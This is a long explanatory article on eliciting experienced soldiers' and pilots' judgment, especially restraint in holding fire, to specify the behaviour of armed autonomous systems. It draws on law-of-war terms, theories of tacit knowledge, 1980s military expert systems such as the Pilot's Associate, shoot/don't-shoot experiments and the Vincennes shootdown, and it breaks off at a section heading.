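# Eliciting Combat Judgment from Experienced Soldiers to Specify Machine Ethics

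## What soldiers know about holding fire, and why it is hard to write down

Soldiers with combat experience are often good at judging when not to fire, but often cannot explain how they do it. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have worked on methods of elicitation, which means getting such knowledge out of experts and into a form that other people or machines can use. For an armed machine, the result is a specification, an explicit statement of what it must, may and must not do with its weapon, expressed as rules, numerical weights or training examples. The field borrows from psychology, military law, philosophy and computer science. Much of it concerns restraint, which means holding fire or using less force when a soldier could have fired and the rules may have allowed it.

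### A decision on the Afghan border

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the Pentagon group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons, has described one such decision. In the spring of 2004 he was with a sniper team on a mountain near the Pakistani border, watching for Taliban fighters. Daylight exposed their position. A girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around them, often glancing at them. She had a radio and was reporting where they were. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left, the gunfight drew out the whole village, and the team had to call for extraction.

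Afterwards the men discussed what they would do next time. In a talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre says they thought they might detain the next civilian who came up and search for a radio. They would then know whether the enemy already knew about them or whether they had a couple of hours. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre's book *Army of None* adds that the team heard the radio chirp as she circled, and took it for her whistling to the goats.

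This decision took several skills. The men had to notice the glances, the loop and the chirp among everything else on a hillside. They had to classify what they saw, and they got the scout right and the radio wrong. They had to predict what she meant to do and what would follow from it, and weigh a child's life against the danger to themselves. Then they had to choose what to do and when, and they thought they had handled this last part badly. A soldier can be good at some of these skills and poor at others, and an interview may bring out what he noticed but nothing about how he weighed it.

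### The legal terms

Scharre tells the story because he thinks killing the girl would have been lawful but wrong. Checking whether it would have been lawful requires some legal terms.

Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, means distinguishing the people and objects that soldiers may lawfully attack from those they may not. The Canadian Office of the Judge Advocate General's *The Soldier's Handbook on the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) lists three kinds of lawful target: combatants who have not surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or lost the ability to defend themselves; civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, for as long as they do so; and military objectives such as an enemy barracks. A soldier in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian and must not attack.

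Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the specific military advantage he anticipates. The Canadian lawyers state that no mathematical formula exists for this, and they ask for an honest and reasonable assessment based on the information available at the time. Positive identification, a phrase from US practice, is a standard of evidence that requires reasonable certainty that whatever is in the sights is a legitimate military target.

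Rules of engagement (ROE) are a military command's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. They must stay within the law but can be much stricter, because they also reflect political aims and the limits of the mission, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), the reference book of US military lawyers. They also change with governments. Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026) reported that in March 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the operation against Iran. Anyone who copies a soldier's habits about when to fire therefore also copies the orders he served under.

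US rules permit soldiers to fire in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or people they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. Soldiers should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the rules do not require it, so a soldier who holds fire in the face of hostile intent is often doing more than his orders require. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US troops may also attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for them to do anything.

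Armies interpret "self-defence" and "hostile intent" differently. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who called the way US troops used these terms "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Most European states interpret them more narrowly. Gaston reports that this can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats, which harms them and sometimes the civilians they are there to protect.

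Scharre thinks the girl was a lawful target because she was scouting for the enemy. The Canadian handbook is less decisive. It states that the law has no set criteria for direct participation, and neither of its lists of examples includes spotting. Elsewhere, though, it counts passing on intelligence about enemy positions as a hostile act by a wounded soldier. The team had also mistaken the radio for whistling, so given what they knew at that moment, the rule about doubt might well have forbidden the shot.

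The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them. Even if the men had seen the radio clearly, a machine built to comply with those laws would not have had to kill her, although Scharre told his audience that it would have. A machine that never fired at anyone would fully comply. His book is more careful and describes a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants. His problem remains, because somebody still has to choose among the things the law allows, and the men on the mountain did that without discussing it.

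### Knowledge that people cannot fully state

The US Army partly acknowledges that its documents do not contain its soldiers' judgment. Troops get the rules of engagement on a pocket card, but the *Operational Law Handbook* warns that they will not be able to consult the card in a crisis and will depend on principles they internalised in training. The training it recommends has two stages, and a soldier can pass the first but fail the second. Soldiers first explain terms such as "hostile intent" to their sergeants. Then the squad goes through a staged encounter, for instance at a checkpoint, where role players start out peaceful, grow agitated, and may end up shooting.

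Philosophers and sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, which a person shows in action but cannot fully state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognise a face among thousands but usually cannot say by what features, because we rely on the features while attending to the face. Polanyi also noted that the police could recover a good deal of this knowledge by having witnesses pick noses and mouths from a collection of pictures, though the witnesses still could not say how they matched the pictures to their memories. Similarly, soldiers who cannot list their cues may still sort photographs or video reliably, and a program could learn from the sorting, but nobody would then have a statement of what the program had learned to look for.

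In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then obeying it. Consulting a rule is itself something one can do well or stupidly. If doing it well took another rule, that rule would need a further one, and so on without end. So a machine that holds the rule "fire only on hostile intent" still needs competence at applying it, and more rules will not supply all of that competence. Philosophers of law make a related point about words with "open texture", whose application to new cases nobody has settled in advance. Ryle's view is also somewhat reassuring for engineers, because he thought know-how was an ability that shows across many varied performances, not a hidden inner possession. A single success might be luck, so on his view the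 test of a machine is whether it holds fire where good soldiers would, over a wide range of cases.

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an operations researcher, criticised the engineers more harshly in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of skill, from the novice who follows rules that ignore context to the expert who sees what the situation calls for. They argued that an expert pressed for his rules falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses, so a program built from his answers would be competent at best. This seems too strong as a claim about everything experts say. The sniper team's idea of searching the next visitor was a sensible rule that the men worked out from experience by talking. The warning applies better to decisions made in seconds. Hubert Dreyfus later took neural networks, which learn from examples, more seriously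 than rule-based programs, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like their bodies and needs.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought the word "tacit" covered three different things, and *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates them.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because it is secret, they assume everyone knows it, or nobody has asked. Anyone familiar with that type of radio could have told the snipers what the chirp was. Good interviewing can recover this kind of knowledge, and once it is written down, it can be given to a machine.

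Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle. Physicists can write out the mechanics, but no rider can use them while riding. A soldier's ability to spot movement on a hillside is probably similar. The soldier's inability to explain it may not matter much, since a machine might do the same job by other means.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding the bicycle through traffic takes this kind of knowledge, because it depends on what drivers in that city expect of each other, and those expectations shift. Collins saw no way to give it to a machine, but he was writing before large language models, which learn many social conventions from text. Whether these models have collective knowledge or only imitate its written traces is still disputed. The snipers' knowledge that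 they should not shoot the girl looks like this kind. Scharre writes that everyone knew it would be wrong "without needing to say it," and they did not work it out on the mountain.

### From judgment to machine behaviour

The same incident shows that what a researcher learns depends on how they elicit it. The men came up with the plan to search the next civilian without prompting. Good questions (what did you hear, what did you take it for, what would have changed your mind?) might have added the glances and the misheard radio. The refusal to shoot shows only in conduct, and only faintly, since a video would show some men not firing at a child with goats and nothing to mark the moment as a decision. We know about it because one of the men thought it worth telling and published it fourteen years later in a book about autonomous weapons.

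Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, described building a knowledge base as a loop: learn the task, choose experts, choose and apply a method, encode the results, check them for gaps and contradictions, and repeat. For an armed machine, the path is longer. A soldier's judgment becomes a report of that judgment, then a structured record, then a specification that has to produce behaviour, and something can be lost at each step.

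| Link | What can go missing | How it might look in the sniper case |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment to report | Cues the soldier never put into words; things hindsight has altered; things he would rather not admit | Nobody mentions the option of shooting, so nobody records its rejection |
| Report to structured record | Order and context; anything the analyst's form has no place for | A slow loop with frequent glances becomes "suspicious movement" |
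| Record to specification | Exceptions; how much one cue counts against another | "Child" becomes an estimated age with a cut-off |
| Specification to behaviour | Whatever the sensors miss; cases unlike the training examples | The machine classes the chirp as whistling, as the men did |

Losses at the start are the hardest to find. Klein and MacGregor point out that less verbal people may avoid a long interview even when they are the best qualified, so knowledge can be lost before any interview begins. Their loop would catch two rules that contradict each other, but it has no obvious way to catch the absence of a rule that no expert voiced, because a knowledge base can be consistent and look complete without it. The foreword to their report also criticizes the next step, in which the usual techniques force an expert's description into whatever format the computer system already uses.

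Public argument about autonomous weapons tends to concentrate on how the finished weapon will perform. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the critics' core objection is that technical limits will keep these weapons from reliably telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. That is a serious worry, but a machine that could always tell them apart might still shoot the girl if the people who wrote its specification had left out whatever stopped the snipers.

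### Why ask soldiers at all

The plainest reason to ask soldiers is that they have made these decisions with poor information and little time, and the law relies on that experience. The Canadian handbook exists because troops in a large war may have no lawyer to call, and the test it repeats is whether a decision was honest and reasonable in the circumstances. An engineer who wants to specify what "reasonable" means will need to know how reasonable soldiers decide.

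Soldiers are also accountable for what they do. ROE bind them, and commanders who fail in their duties under the law of war can face disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Soldiers have therefore had reason to think about when firing is justified. But the risk of punishment also gives a soldier reason to describe a bad shooting as more justified than it was, and his liability does not pass to the machine along with his judgment.

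There are also cases that no rule covers. Klein and MacGregor observe that expertise often shows only at the edges of a field, on rare problems that textbooks leave out. An experienced soldier can look at a new problem of this kind and say what he would do, even though nobody drafting rules could have listed it beforehand.

However, soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people, at rates researchers have measured. They also learned their trade as the ones shooting, and the interviews don't include the Afghan villagers whom a mistake would harm. If Gaston's investigator was right about hostile intent, a machine that faithfully copied US practice in 2011 would have reproduced one of the causes of civilian deaths.

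The alternatives also have problems. Designers could work from the law alone, but *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* (2015) describes treaty and customary law as "not easily translated" into operational guidance and rules of engagement, and the law does not specify which lawful shots to decline. Designers could also ask the public, in whose name armies fight. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) did this for driverless cars, gathering some forty million choices between imagined accidents. But respondents in such a survey are told who everyone in the scene is, whereas the snipers had to work out for themselves that the goatherd was a scout.

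Designers could instead start from moral philosophy. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues do so in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of their work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They propose to score a weapon in simulated missions, such as an attack on a convoy near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. A number records legal compliance: 0 for an illegal use, 1 for the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and more for anything better. Letters record ethical capabilities beyond the law. An A, for example, stands for double intention, the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that an attacker must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also actively try to reduce them, and accept sacrifices in doing so.

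A D stands for help with what Arkin and colleagues call the soldier's dilemma, in which an attack meets the legal requirement but the choice about lethal force is still hard. Their example is a child soldier who is openly hostile. They write that the law may allow the shot, but ask whether another course of action is available. The principle includes this question but no answer, and they cite Scharre's book for the dilemma itself.

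## Writing pilots' knowledge into rules: the Pilot's Associate and its contemporaries

In the 1980s, engineers had a standard way of filling the kind of gap that Arkin and colleagues leave. They found someone who made the decision well, asked him how he did it, and typed his answers into a computer as rules. The US military tried this with fighter pilots from 1985 and later with helicopter crews.

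### How engineers built an expert system

An expert system is a program that reasons from rules that engineers have taken from experts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that some researchers preferred the name "knowledge system" because it left open whether the knowledge amounted to expertise. They also pointed out that a machine can perform very well with no explicit knowledge, as an autopilot does. Explicit rules were attractive because people could read them, argue about them and change them.

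One well-known early system was MYCIN, which diagnosed infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the group that built it, describes how a "knowledge engineer" worked between the doctor and the program. The engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and then help the doctor lay out the main concepts and how they were related. The group found this the hardest stage, partly because experts talk to outsiders in a simplified vocabulary that is probably inadequate for solving difficult problems.

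After that the rules came quickly. One rule was that if the organism came from the blood, is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program prompted for a certainty rating on a scale of 1 to 10 and stored the answer, 9, as 0.9.

A long period of testing followed. The engineer ran old cases to see whether the new rule had broken anything, and took any failures back to the expert. The expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and the two of them changed the rules again. They stopped when a substantial number of cases had produced no problems. This method works best where there are many cases and somebody eventually learns the right answer, but a soldier who holds fire often never finds out whether the other man was a threat.

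### A rule about landing gear

Rouse and Hammer (1990), in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA, worked through an example from the cockpit. Suppose a program has to interpret what a pilot is doing with his landing gear. A simple rule might be that if he lowers it when the aircraft is less than 2,000 feet above the ground, with a vertical speed below some limit, he is making a normal landing. But pilots have many reasons to depart from this pattern:

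- He lowers the gear early because the hydraulics are failing and may not work later.
- He lowers it very late because an engine is damaged, and with the gear down he might be unable to climb away for a second attempt.
- He raises and lowers it several times because it will not lock.
- He gives up on it and lands on the belly.
- He leaves it down after take-off because the hydraulics have failed and he intends to land again at once.
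- He is landing on a highway that the program has no record of.
- The altitude reading is wrong.

An engineer can repair the rule, but the repair may need exceptions too. Height is a poor test if the runway is on a plateau, so Rouse and Hammer suggest using distance from the runway, but that would fail on the highway. They also warn that asking the pilot which measurements to use may not help, because the ones he mentions when he explains himself are not necessarily the best. Soldiers watching for an attack have a harder task than the program, because someone planning an attack usually tries to mislead them, whereas the pilot is not trying to mislead the program.

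### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Writers on expert systems usually credit the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on DENDRAL, an early program for analysing chemical compounds. The phrase means that the work of getting knowledge into an expert system limits it more than the reasoning software or the speed of the computer does. The DENDRAL team had run into this problem by 1970. The phrase covers several difficulties with different causes.

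Building an expert system took time, and MYCIN's builders thought the slow cycle of testing and revision was among the key problems. Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell called knowledge engineering perhaps the largest problem in developing a system like the Pilot's Associate, in the proceedings of a workshop on cockpit software (Taylor and Reising, *The Human-Electronic Crew*, 1995). Different parts of the combat software also needed their own versions of the same plan, several engineers had to keep these consistent, and new tactics and equipment kept making the plans out of date.

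Part of Honeywell's remedy was to record pilots in a simulator instead of questioning them. Its engineers picked out cases where a pilot achieved a known goal by a method the software lacked. A learning program then worked out how the pilot's actions had produced the result and generalised this into a new plan. Miller and Riley report that the time needed to add a tactical plan fell from about a week to about an hour, although they had tried the method on only one branch of the knowledge, mostly about defeating surface-to-air missile sites.

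Saving time does not help if the expert cannot state what he knows. Knowledge engineers described a paradox of expertise, in which people stop attending to the steps of a task as they get better at it, so the best performers may give the worst explanations. Rouse and Hammer's experience with pilots fits this, though they did not compare experts with novices. Pilots described events and detailed examples when the engineers wanted goals and plans. Some pilots liked a head-up display full of symbols and others wanted very few, but neither group could explain why.

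Pilots also tended to answer the engineers' questions even when they were the wrong questions. If an engineer asked at what range the software should report that one radar blip had split into two, the pilot would probably name a range, although the right answer depended on whether he was attacking those aircraft or they were attacking him. Better questions can fix this problem, and the Critical Decision Method, an interview that takes an expert back through one real incident, was partly a response to it.

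Experts can also disagree. Rouse and Hammer considered this a minor problem among fighter pilots, because the disagreements they saw were mostly about taste or trivial details. Miller and Riley thought operators differed so much that nobody could field one general system for all of them. Rouse and Hammer also point out that a preference nobody can explain cannot go into the knowledge base. Leaving out a preference about display clutter does little harm, but the same practice would have left out the snipers' unspoken refusal to shoot the girl.

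Rules also affect each other. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the existing ones, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first because they found it hard to say how strong a piece of evidence was without comparing it to others. Software could catch some clashes, such as two rules that drew opposite conclusions from the same premises.

Brittleness is the tendency of a program to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* attributes it to incomplete models of the world and fallible problem-solving methods. The presence of an enemy makes brittleness worse. In *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants*, Cochran, Miller and Bullemer (1996) compared combat cockpits with oil refineries and estimated that designers could list "perhaps 25%" of a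 military pilot's possible problems in advance. The figure is a rough guess in a table, but all three worked at Honeywell, which had years of experience with these systems. The usual answer to brittleness was to build software that cooperated with people rather than replacing them.

### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA and the US Air Force designed the Pilot's Associate on that principle, as a kind of electronic crew member for a single-seat fighter. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five cooperating parts. One "assessor" tracked the outside world and another tracked the aircraft's systems. A tactics planner and a mission planner dealt with immediate threats and their effects on the plan the pilot had been given before take-off. The fifth part, the pilot-vehicle interface, connected the other four to the pilot.

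The interface had to infer what the pilot was trying to do without asking him. Its knowledge base was a graph of actions, plans and goals, connected by rules. If the pilot raised the landing gear, four plans could explain it: a climb, an abandoned landing, a belly landing, or an attempt to get the gear to lock. The program chose among them by checking conditions such as how many wheels were working. Other links marked plans that could not be active together and listed the information each plan required. The knowledge base had more than five hundred of these information requirements, and the program chose displays to meet them.

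The engineers designed this structure before they collected most of the knowledge. They gave pilots paper forms and required them to express what they knew in the design's terms. The result needed considerable rework before it performed adequately, and the engineers rarely asked the pilots whether the reworked version was still right. Later, they often did not write down a pilot's comments. They changed the part of the graph that was causing the trouble, and that change was the only record of the comments.

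Rouse and Hammer, whose company worked on the interface, think it is naive to assume that the original comments are useful in themselves. They may be right about choosing displays. But after a bad shooting, investigators would want to know whether the faulty rule came from the expert or from the engineer who edited the expert's comments, and this method gives them no way to find out.

Lizza, Banks and Whelan gave a candid account of two later prototypes in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium. In Demonstration 2X, a pilot in a simulator flew alone at 200 feet and 450 knots to attack a column of tanks. When an unexpected missile site appeared, the software chose whether to avoid it, a longer-term response, or evade it, a short-term one. This choice, based mainly on distance, was the only decision the tactics planner could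 make. The software then replanned all or part of the route.

The demonstration ran in real time, which was better than its target, but Lizza and colleagues discounted this result. They called the system a "functional skeleton", and they had done one of the heaviest calculations, a map of how dangerous each point was to the aircraft, before the simulation started.

Demonstration 3, scheduled for October 1990, used a simulated Navy F/A-18 and updated the danger map during the mission. Its attack planner had templates for standard weapon deliveries and for tactics with a second aircraft, and adapted them to the situation. Lizza and colleagues thought it still lacked the depth to be robust. Both prototypes had a working framework before they had enough knowledge to fill it.

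### Testing the knowledge base against a pilot

Rouse and Hammer wanted to find out what was missing from the interface's knowledge base. Flight tests might not reveal this, because test planners leave out situations they have not thought of. So the researchers showed a recorded mission to a retired Air Force pilot with five thousand flying hours and encouraged him to point out anything wrong with the displays. In the mission, four advanced fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers on their way to attack an enemy airbase.

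They treated his agreement as weak evidence, since a pilot who accepts a display may just not have noticed a problem. They learned more from his objections. When he objected, they tried to work backwards through the graph, asking which information requirement had produced the display, whether the right plan had triggered that requirement, and whether the program had been right to activate that plan. They also wanted to propose wrong displays on purpose, because a pilot's rejection of these would strongly support the rules, but they found it hard to think of good ones on the spot.

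They found 22 problems in 37 minutes. Only one came from a wrong number, a setting for screen size. Most came from things the knowledge base did not represent, so the backward search usually ended early because there was no faulty link to find. For example, the graph could not express a pilot's need to know where certain friendly aircraft were.

Another problem came from a tactical rule that zoomed the display in to a range of 50 nautical miles when an enemy missile was homing in on the fighter's radar. The rule treated the pilot as if he were only defending himself, and the closer view hid his own attack, including the missile he had already fired. He needed to see that missile because he had to keep his radar on until it could guide itself, before he could turn it off to defeat the incoming one.

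Rouse and Hammer identified two underlying causes. Many decisions used too few inputs, and engineers had often written a function without writing a decision about when to use it. For example, the software announced routine jobs it had done for the pilot, such as retuning a radio, because nobody had considered whether it should. They write that designers often learn only from experience that a function is not always appropriate. A designer who programmed a weapon to attack before deciding when it should not would risk the same mistake with much worse results.

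Rouse and Hammer acknowledge that one pilot and one mission cannot show how common such gaps are. The pilot also knew the Pilot's Associate very well, so he may have overlooked things a newcomer would have questioned.

### Helicopter crews and the decisions they kept

The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program for a two-seat attack and scout helicopter. Its software had separate planners for routes, survivability, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. It also inferred what the crew was doing and arranged the displays to match, but now the crew could see the inference. Four small buttons in front of each pilot showed the current mission task and the main tasks of the pilot, the copilot and the software, and the crew could press them to correct a wrong inference.

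*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, by Miller and Matthew Hannen of Boeing (1999), reports simulator tests with eight pilots in early 1998. Each crew flew two full missions with the associate and two with only the helicopter's advanced sensors and other equipment. With the associate, pilots' average workload rating fell from 57 to 46 on a standard scale, and they felt more effective. They could switch off any of the interface's functions during the full missions, but none did. The workload and effectiveness results are the opinions of eight people, reported by developers of the system, who were still analysing the objective performance data.

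The crew kept the decision to attack. In Miller's scenario, the sensors detect an unexpected enemy and the software activates an "actions on contact" task, which covers evasive manoeuvre, a sensor scan and a report. The attack task becomes active only after the crew has decided to engage and the software has inferred that decision. The system could recommend a firing position and bring up the weapons display. Pilots could also approve in advance which tasks the software might take over. For example, they might let it send the contact report on its own or only with the copilot's approval. The simulator tests did not include this advance approval feature.

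Other programs set similar limits. According to a paper in Taylor and Reising's volume, a German assistant for military transport crews does not intervene in weapon systems without the pilot's orders. Aircrew at the workshop were willing to accept an electronic crew member if it did not surprise them and they remained in charge.

A pilot who is in charge may still not use his own judgment. Miller and Riley describe experiments in which people played a simple computer game and could let the computer handle one of the tasks. Over a third of the airline pilots kept using the automation throughout the periods when it was failing, whereas students quickly stopped.

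### Tactics without restraint

Neither Rouse and Hammer nor Miller describes any rule for holding fire, and Lizza and colleagues mention none among the functions of their prototypes. The knowledge in these systems was about surviving and attacking effectively. The danger map combined what enemy weapons could reach with what they could see, and had no term for people on the ground whom an attack might harm. The attack templates covered how to deliver a weapon. The complete rule bases were much larger than the published descriptions and may have required identifying a target before firing, but the engineers do not describe setting out to collect pilots' expertise in restraint.

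There was little need to write rules of engagement into the software, since the pilot still decided when to fire. Those rules came from outside it. In a keynote to the workshop, a Royal Air Force group captain explained that pilots might have to identify a target by eye because commanders did not fully trust the sensors. He said the rules were also the politicians' last means of controlling events on the battlefield, so he did not expect better technology to give pilots much more freedom. He was talking about limits on how people could use such systems, and did not suggest programming those limits into the software.

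Restraint would also have been awkward to represent. The Pilot's Associate inferred plans from something the pilot did, and a pilot who holds fire may do nothing that the program can detect. Rouse and Hammer mention that pilots sometimes abandon a plan just by not continuing with it, and that detecting this required changes to the reasoning software. Honeywell's learning program had a similar limit, because it learned from goals that pilots had achieved. In the helicopter tests, the software occasionally started "actions on contact" when the crew intended to carry on past the enemy. The crews' reasons were probably tactical, but the software still misclassified a decision to leave the enemy alone as the start of a response.

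The clearest attempt to write a prohibition into rules was meant to protect pilots from cockpit automation. Zenyuh, Small, Hammer and Greenberg, also in Taylor and Reising's volume, describe asking pilots for principles to govern that automation and getting ones that everyone accepted but nobody could program, such as "The system must never seize control from the pilot." They added an exception for saving the pilot's life, then narrowed it so that the system could take control only if the aircraft was about to hit the ground and the pilot could not recover in time.

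This version still required them to define "imminent ground impact", which engineers can calculate from the aircraft's height, speed and course. The US definition of hostile intent also depends on the word "imminent", but no instrument measures how close a person is to attacking.

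## Deciding whose judgment to copy: how often people shoot wrongly

No instrument measures hostile intent, so designers who want a machine to recognise it have to start with people who can. Before copying a soldier's judgment, they need to know how often he shoots someone harmless and how often he fails to shoot a real threat.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse decisions about whether to shoot. The hit rate is the share of hostile people a shooter fires at, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people he fires at. Neither rate is much use alone, because he could get a perfect hit rate by firing at everyone or a false-alarm rate of zero by firing at no one.

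The theory assumes that everyone he meets gives him some impression of threat, and that he fires when the impression passes a threshold. Impressions from harmless people form one bell curve. Impressions from hostile people form another, further up the scale, and the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

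d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A shooter with a negative criterion leans towards firing, one with a positive criterion leans towards holding fire, and one with a criterion of zero leans neither way.

Suppose a soldier fires at 90% of hostile people and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.56 and a criterion of zero. If 20 of his 1,000 encounters are with hostile people, he will shoot 18 of them, but he will also shoot 98 of the 980 harmless people. That is more than five harmless people for every hostile person he shoots.

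He can reduce this number without getting any better at telling hostile people from harmless ones. If he raises his criterion to about 1.04, his false-alarm rate falls to 1% and he shoots about 10 harmless people, but he now shoots only 12 of the 20 hostile ones. Which result is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the theory doesn't specify that. A machine that copied him would copy his judgment about how bad each mistake is, as well as his ability to recognize threats.

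### Experiments with a shoot button

The best-known experiments use a simple video game. Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, showed players photographs of places such as parks and apartment buildings, where a Black or white man suddenly appeared holding a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. Half the men had guns. Players had 850 milliseconds to press one button to shoot or another to hold fire. The researchers tested 124 Denver police officers, 127 civilians from the same city, and 113 officers from 14 states. They then tested 31 more Denver officers and 45 more civilians with a limit of 630 milliseconds.

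Officers were slightly faster than civilians and better at telling guns from other objects. The table below applies the Denver groups' average d′ and c to the 1,000 encounters in the earlier example. The results are rough because they leave out trials where players ran out of time, and because players who knew that hostile people were rare would probably have fired less readily.

| Group | Time limit | Average d′ | Hostile people shot, of 20 | Harmless people shot, of 980 |
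|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver police | 850 ms | 3.5 | 19 | about 40 |
| Denver civilians | 850 ms | 3.2 | 19 | about 60 |
| Denver police | 630 ms | 2.3 | 18 | about 150 |
| Denver civilians | 630 ms | 1.4 | 17 | about 310 |

Time mattered more than training here, since the hurried officers did worse than the civilians who had an extra fifth of a second. Choosing experts would therefore achieve little if designers copied decisions the experts had made in a rush.

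The game also had values built into its scoring. Shooting an armed man earned 10 points and failing to shoot him lost 40, while holding fire on an unarmed man earned 5 and shooting him lost 20. The gap between the right and wrong choice was therefore 50 points for an armed man and 25 for an unarmed one, so a player who only wanted points should have leaned towards shooting. With 850 milliseconds, the officers on average favoured neither shooting nor holding fire.

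Correll and colleagues mainly tested whether race changed the decision to shoot. In both versions, civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black men than for shooting white men. The officers' bias was weaker or absent. But in the slower version, both officers and civilians took longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white one. Correll and colleagues suggest that training helps officers control the final decision even though the stereotype still slows them down. The evidence for this is fairly weak because the difference in threshold bias between the groups was not statistically significant in the first study and was borderline in the second.

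Later results are mixed. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, ran the game with German police students and civilians, with Arab and white men as targets. They found no bias with the short time limit. With the longer one, both groups showed bias and performed similarly. They also describe a 2013 experiment by Sim and colleagues in which special-unit officers, whom a designer looking for experts might well have chosen, were more biased in their threshold for shooting than patrol officers or civilians.

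Practice improves performance, but the improvement may not last. Correll and colleagues had 58 students play twice on one day and twice more two days later. The racial difference in threshold disappeared in the second game each day but had returned at the start of the second day. The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) described a later experiment with undergraduates in which "the benefits of practice were completely erased". The researchers suggested studying training that mirrors the conditions of the test.

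Among the officers from 14 states, those who had trained more in live building searches against actors firing non-lethal ammunition had a higher d′ and tended to be more reluctant to shoot. Hours in the classroom, on the range or with interactive video predicted neither. The correlations were small (0.20 and 0.17), and better officers may have sought out more of this training.

*Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that people who were worse at stopping an action they were about to take, an ability psychologists call response inhibition, shot more civilians in a simulator. Some volunteers then trained on inhibition tasks for three one-hour sessions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, they tended to shoot fewer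 civilians afterwards, while volunteers who trained in visual search did not improve.

If that result holds for soldiers, what looks like seasoned judgment may partly be a general ability to stop oneself from acting, which a machine would not need to learn from anybody. But Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, who moved this research to live fire in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, pointed out that earlier studies of this kind used untrained people, simulated weapons or both.

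Most of these games give players no reason to expect danger from a particular person, whereas real shooters usually have some information beforehand. When experimenters first gave police and civilians a description of the suspect, as a dispatcher would, the racial bias in their decisions disappeared. They also chose better when the description was correct.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a routine flight to Dubai along a commercial airway. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) notes that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while many of the crew in the combat information centre thought it was descending.

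The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* the year before, the *Vincennes* had been fighting Iranian boats that morning, and the crew took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. On the usual account, trained operators expected an attacking fighter and misread the altitude to match that expectation. In signal detection terms, the expectation had lowered their criterion before the evidence arrived. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, blamed stress for much of the gap between the recorded data and what the crew remembered.

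Dotterway disputes this. She compared the recorded data with the crew's testimony and interviewed the captain, Will Rogers. She sided with his account, in which a problem with track numbers and the presence of another aircraft contributed to the error. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell the two aircraft apart and that nothing in the system corrected them.

The disagreement affects whether a machine might have done better. If the crew misread good data, a program reading the same data might not have fired. But if they matched the airliner to another aircraft's track, a program using that track could have made the same mistake, even without stress.

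### What soldiers told the Army

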